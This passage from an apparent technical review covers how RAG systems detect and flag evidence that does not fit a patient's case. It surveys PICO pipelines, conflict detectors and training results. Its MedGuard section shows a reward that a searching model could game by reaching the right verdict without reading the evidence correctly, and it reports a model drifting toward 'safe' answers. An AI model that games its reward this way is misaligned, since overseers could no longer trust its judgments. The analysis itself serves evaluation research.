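This wording is untested. It includes the second sentence because naming a check can also cause false alarms. When models had to name the kind of conflict, they began to report conflicts that weren't there.

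### Comparing PICO step by step

That prompt asks the model to do several things at once. A pipeline does them one at a time, so a developer can see which step went wrong. *LingSante MedGuard Technical Report* (2026) provides a good test case, in which a response recommended a statin, a cholesterol-lowering drug, to a patient whose LDL cholesterol was 195 milligrams per decilitre. The response cited US Preventive Services Task Force guidance that excludes people with levels above 190.

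1. The model extracts the PICO of the question from the conversation. If a fact that could change the advice is missing, it asks for it.
2. It extracts the PICO of the source. It has to read the eligibility rules as well as the recommendation, because the exclusion may not appear in the passage that the search returned.
3. It compares the two part by part and marks each as "matches", "differs" or "unknown". The third option prevents it from treating a missing fact as a match.
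4. It judges whether each difference could change the decision, using the threshold above.
5. It writes a flag for the differences that pass.

In the statin case, the third step might produce this:

| Part | Patient | Guidance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | LDL cholesterol of 195 | Excludes LDL cholesterol above 190 | Differs |
| Intervention | Statin | Statin | Matches |
| Comparator | No statin | No statin | Matches |
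| Outcome | Heart attacks and strokes | Heart attacks and strokes | Matches |

The fourth step takes some medical knowledge. The patient falls outside the guidance, but that is no argument against a statin, because people with cholesterol this high are at greater risk and other guidelines generally advise treating them. The difference can still affect the decision, since such a patient may need a stronger dose or a test for an inherited cause. The flag could therefore read:

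> The guidance I cited doesn't cover people with LDL cholesterol above 190, and yours is 195. This isn't a reason to avoid a statin, because levels this high usually need treatment. I suggest asking your doctor which dose is right and whether to test for an inherited cause.

A pipeline that stopped after the third step would have produced a correct but alarming caveat. Errors also accumulate across the five steps. If each step is right 90% of the time and the errors are independent, all five are right for only 59% of answers. The second and fourth steps look weakest, because models describe a trial's population less well than its treatment or outcome, and they tend to assume that a finding from a similar study applies.

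Some published systems use PICO for part of this work. *PICOs-RAG* (2025) rewrites the user's question in PICO form before searching. For a question about a blocked nose, the ordinary search had returned the case of a 69-year-old man with pneumonia. On 500 queries, the rewriting raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from 66.6% to 74.6% by one scoring method and from 19.0% to 56.4% by another. Better searches return fewer misfits, but the rewriting happens before the search, so it can't check whether the results fit the question. *When Retrieval Helps and Distracts* (2026) includes a prompt that has a model break a health claim into PICO, assess the evidence, and call the claim supported, contradicted or unaddressed. The prompt has no separate verdict for evidence that supports the claim, but in a different group of people.

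### Systems that detect conflict

Systems for handling conflict between sources are more developed. Of three such systems, one includes a written report of what it detects in its answer, another expresses it as numbers, and the third uses it to choose which kind of answer to give.

CARE-RAG, the system in *Rethinking All Evidence* (2025), checks whether a model's own answers conflict with the pages it retrieves. The main model first answers the question several times from memory, looking each time for a view that differs from its earlier ones. It then cuts the retrieved pages down to their relevant claims. A smaller model, trained on conflicts labelled by a larger model, compares the answers with the claims and writes a report on whether they conflict and why. The main model then receives the answers, the claims and the report, and is encouraged to mention any uncertainty it can't resolve.

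With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, CARE-RAG answered 63.9% of one set of factual questions correctly, compared with 40.3% for standard RAG. It scored 60.3% without its conflict report, so most of the gain came from other parts of the system. The test scored each answer against a reference answer, so it measured whether the model chose the right side of a conflict, not whether it told the reader about the conflict.

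*Seeing through the Conflict* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes Transparent Conflict Resolution (TCR), a system that looks for conflict between a retrieved page and the model's own memory. TCR uses two encoders, programs that turn a text into a list of numbers. The researchers trained the first to give similar numbers to sentences on the same subject, even if they contradict each other, and the second to give similar numbers only to sentences that state the same fact. If two texts get similar numbers from the first encoder but very different numbers from the second, they probably conflict. TCR also estimates whether the model could answer without the page.

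TCR feeds these signals to the model as a soft prompt, a set of numbers learned in training and placed before the input text. TCR detected conflicts between simple facts with an F1 of 84.3%, compared with 71.2% for prompting, and misleading pages overrode the model's correct knowledge 29.3 percentage points less often. Readers can't see the soft prompt, so they learn of a conflict only if the model mentions it.

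Ye and colleagues also derive a formula for how many errors bad pages add when a system has a conflict detector:

```
extra errors = (1 − ρ) × γ × (β − ε) + ρ × [(1 − α) × β + α × ζ − ε]
```

The first part comes from false alarms and the second from bad pages. The table applies the formula to the eager and selective models, treating misfits as bad pages. The last three rates are invented for illustration.

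| Symbol | Meaning | Eager | Selective |
|---|---|---|---|
| `ρ` | Share of searches that return bad pages | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| `α` | Share of bad pages that the detector misses | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| `γ` | Share of good pages that set off a false alarm | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| `β` | Error rate after an alarm | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| `ζ` | Error rate after a missed bad page | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| `ε` | Error rate with good pages and no alarm | 0.05 | 0.05 |
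| | Extra errors | 0.040 | 0.044 |

A false alarm raises the chance of an error only from 5% to 10%, but false alarms account for half of the eager model's extra errors. The two models end up with almost the same number of errors, but the eager one raises 58 alarms per 100 answers and the selective one raises 22. The formula leaves out the reader's time. Including it would favour the selective model if every alarm became a caveat.

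EvidentialRAG makes an explicit choice about whether to mention a disagreement. Hossain, Shayoni and Mridha (2026), in *EVIDENTIALRAG*, have a small model read each passage and score how strongly it supports each candidate answer. They convert the scores into amounts of belief and ignorance that add up to 1. Suppose one passage puts 0.8 on answer A and another puts 0.8 on answer B, and each leaves 0.2 as ignorance. Then

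```
conflict         = 0.8 × 0.8         = 0.64
shared ignorance = 0.2 × 0.2         = 0.04
uncertainty      = 0.04 + 0.6 × 0.64 = 0.42
```

The 0.6 setting determines how much of the conflict counts as uncertainty. The system answers directly when uncertainty is below 0.35, describes the disagreement from 0.35 up to 0.65, and declines to give a definite answer at 0.65 or above. In this example, it would tell the reader that the sources disagree.

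| On questions with ambiguous evidence | Corrective RAG | EvidentialRAG |
|---|---|---|
| Recognises the disagreement and summarises both sides | 35.2% | 51.2% |
| Makes an unsupported or contradicted claim | 45.3% | 34.8% |
| Declines to give a definite answer | 25.1% | 39.2% |

Corrective RAG is an earlier system that checks the quality of retrieved pages. EvidentialRAG's first two figures include an adjustment from a human audit. The first row is close to a measure of flagging, so this result is the most relevant of the three. EvidentialRAG also declined to answer more often, but that doesn't fully explain the result, because a separate measure of factual quality rose from 38.5 to 47.1. On ordinary questions, it was about as accurate as Corrective RAG (53.8% against 54.1%).

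EvidentialRAG adds passages one at a time, and its formulas imply that their order affects the result. If a third passage that also puts 0.8 on A joins the two above, the order A, B, A gives an uncertainty of 0.22 and the system answers directly, but the order A, A, B gives 0.47 and the system reports a disagreement. The search engine's ranking could therefore determine whether the system tells the reader about the dissenting source. The system can also treat weak agreement as conflict. If two passages each put a third of their belief on A and leave the rest as ignorance, the uncertainty is 0.44, which is high enough for it to report a disagreement.

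All three systems were built for questions with short factual answers. Two trials in different patients can have different results and both be right. A system that treats the results as competing answers would report a conflict when it should explain who was in each trial. For medical questions, the PICO comparison should come first.

### Training models to handle evidence

Training can make a model carry out these steps without detailed instructions. Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *From Evidence to Judgment*, trained four open models on fewer than 1,000 examples. Each model learned to write down, before answering, whether each document supported an answer, what kind of conflict the documents had, and whether the evidence was sufficient. The conflict categories came from CONFLICTS.

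Training most clearly improved the models' decisions about when not to answer. Their F1 score for refusing when the documents couldn't support an answer was at most 0.43 before training and at least 0.83 afterwards. The trained models did about as well with a 40-word prompt as with one of nearly 2,000 words, whereas the untrained models' scores varied widely. With the short prompt, training on the written steps also worked better than training on the final answers alone.

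Some of this gain may not carry over to other questions. All 128 test questions that called for a refusal came from a published collection that also supplied refusals for training, so the models may have partly learned to recognise the collection's style. The effect on how models described disagreements was less consistent. With the long prompt, the score for responding appropriately to each kind of conflict rose from 0.72 to 0.81 for Llama-3.1-8B but fell from 0.81 to 0.78 for Qwen2.5-7B. The AI judges that produced those scores agreed only moderately with people (kappa of 0.41).

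Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs, depends on what the reward measures. MedGuard, described in a November 2026 report, is a model that reads another model's medical answer, labels it safe or unsafe, and gives a reason. Its developers trained one component by rewarding it for picking the rule that applied to a case and for explaining the choice well, but they rewarded the explanation only when the judgement was right. This is close to rewarding a model for correctly judging whether evidence applies to a case.

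A second component searches for evidence, and its reward is less suitable. It received 1.1 points for a correct answer in the right format and 0.1 for searching at all. It lost points for failed searches, and a wrong answer scored −0.15. The reward didn't measure whether the component had read the evidence correctly, so it could search, misunderstand whom a guideline covered, and still receive the full 1.2 points if it reached the right verdict.

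Training labels can also encourage over-flagging. The team's data labelled both minor and major drug interactions unsafe, which ignores the H in the threshold rule. But when the team trained a 4-billion-parameter model with a standard version of reinforcement learning, it drifted towards answering "safe", and its F1 for spotting drugs that were wrong for a patient's condition fell from 58.0% to 18.5%.

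The team got better results by having specialised teacher models score the smaller model's own outputs. The largest version averaged an F1 of 87.4% over 11 test sets, ahead of Claude Fable 5 at 84.8%. The set most like checking whether evidence fits a case covers whether a drug suits the patient's condition. On that set, the largest version scored only 63.1%, compared with 66.7% for Fable 5.

Another approach is to train the model to hedge more accurately. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, a method that improved how well a model's hedging matched its uncertainty. This helps with doubt about the answer, but whether the evidence applies to the case is a separate question. A model can be rightly certain of what SPRINT found and still need to tell a person with diabetes that the trial excluded people with the condition.

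Developers' published guidelines are close to the threshold rule. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec tell models to express uncertainty when it would or should affect what the user does, and to take more care when the stakes are high. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude calls for calibrated uncertainty and treats unnecessary warnings and caveats as a fault. These are general principles, so a model that follows them still has to work out that a trial's entry criteria matter to the person asking.

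### Whether readers act on a flag

A flag avoids harm only if the reader notices and acts on it. Some evidence suggests that expressions of doubt can change decisions. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions, some of them with answers from a fictional AI search engine. When the engine expressed doubt in the first person, people agreed with it less often and got more questions right, apparently because they followed fewer of its wrong answers. Impersonal wording such as "it's not clear" had weaker effects that were not statistically significant. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) examines the opposite problem, too much trust in confident answers.

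The hedges in the 2024 experiment gave no reason for the doubt and weren't about whether a study applied to a particular person. A flag that names a specific difference might be more persuasive, or readers might decide that the difference doesn't apply to them. The flag's position probably matters too, since a correction that takes up a twentieth of a long answer is easy to skip. Models may also say least when it matters most, since *Consistent but Miscalibrated* cites research in which they were less likely to explain probabilities when a situation was more severe or the user sounded anxious.

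Readers who see many needless flags could also learn to ignore the useful ones. Of the 20 people with a material misfit, the selective model correctly flags 14 and the eager model 18. Suppose readers act on half of the selective model's correct flags but only a third of the eager model's. The selective model then protects 7 people and the eager model 6. The eager model protects fewer people whenever readers act on its correct flags less than 78% (14/18) as often as on the selective model's. An experiment could measure how often readers act on correct flags by giving people a long series of answers from either a selective or an eager model and recording what they decide each time a flag is right.
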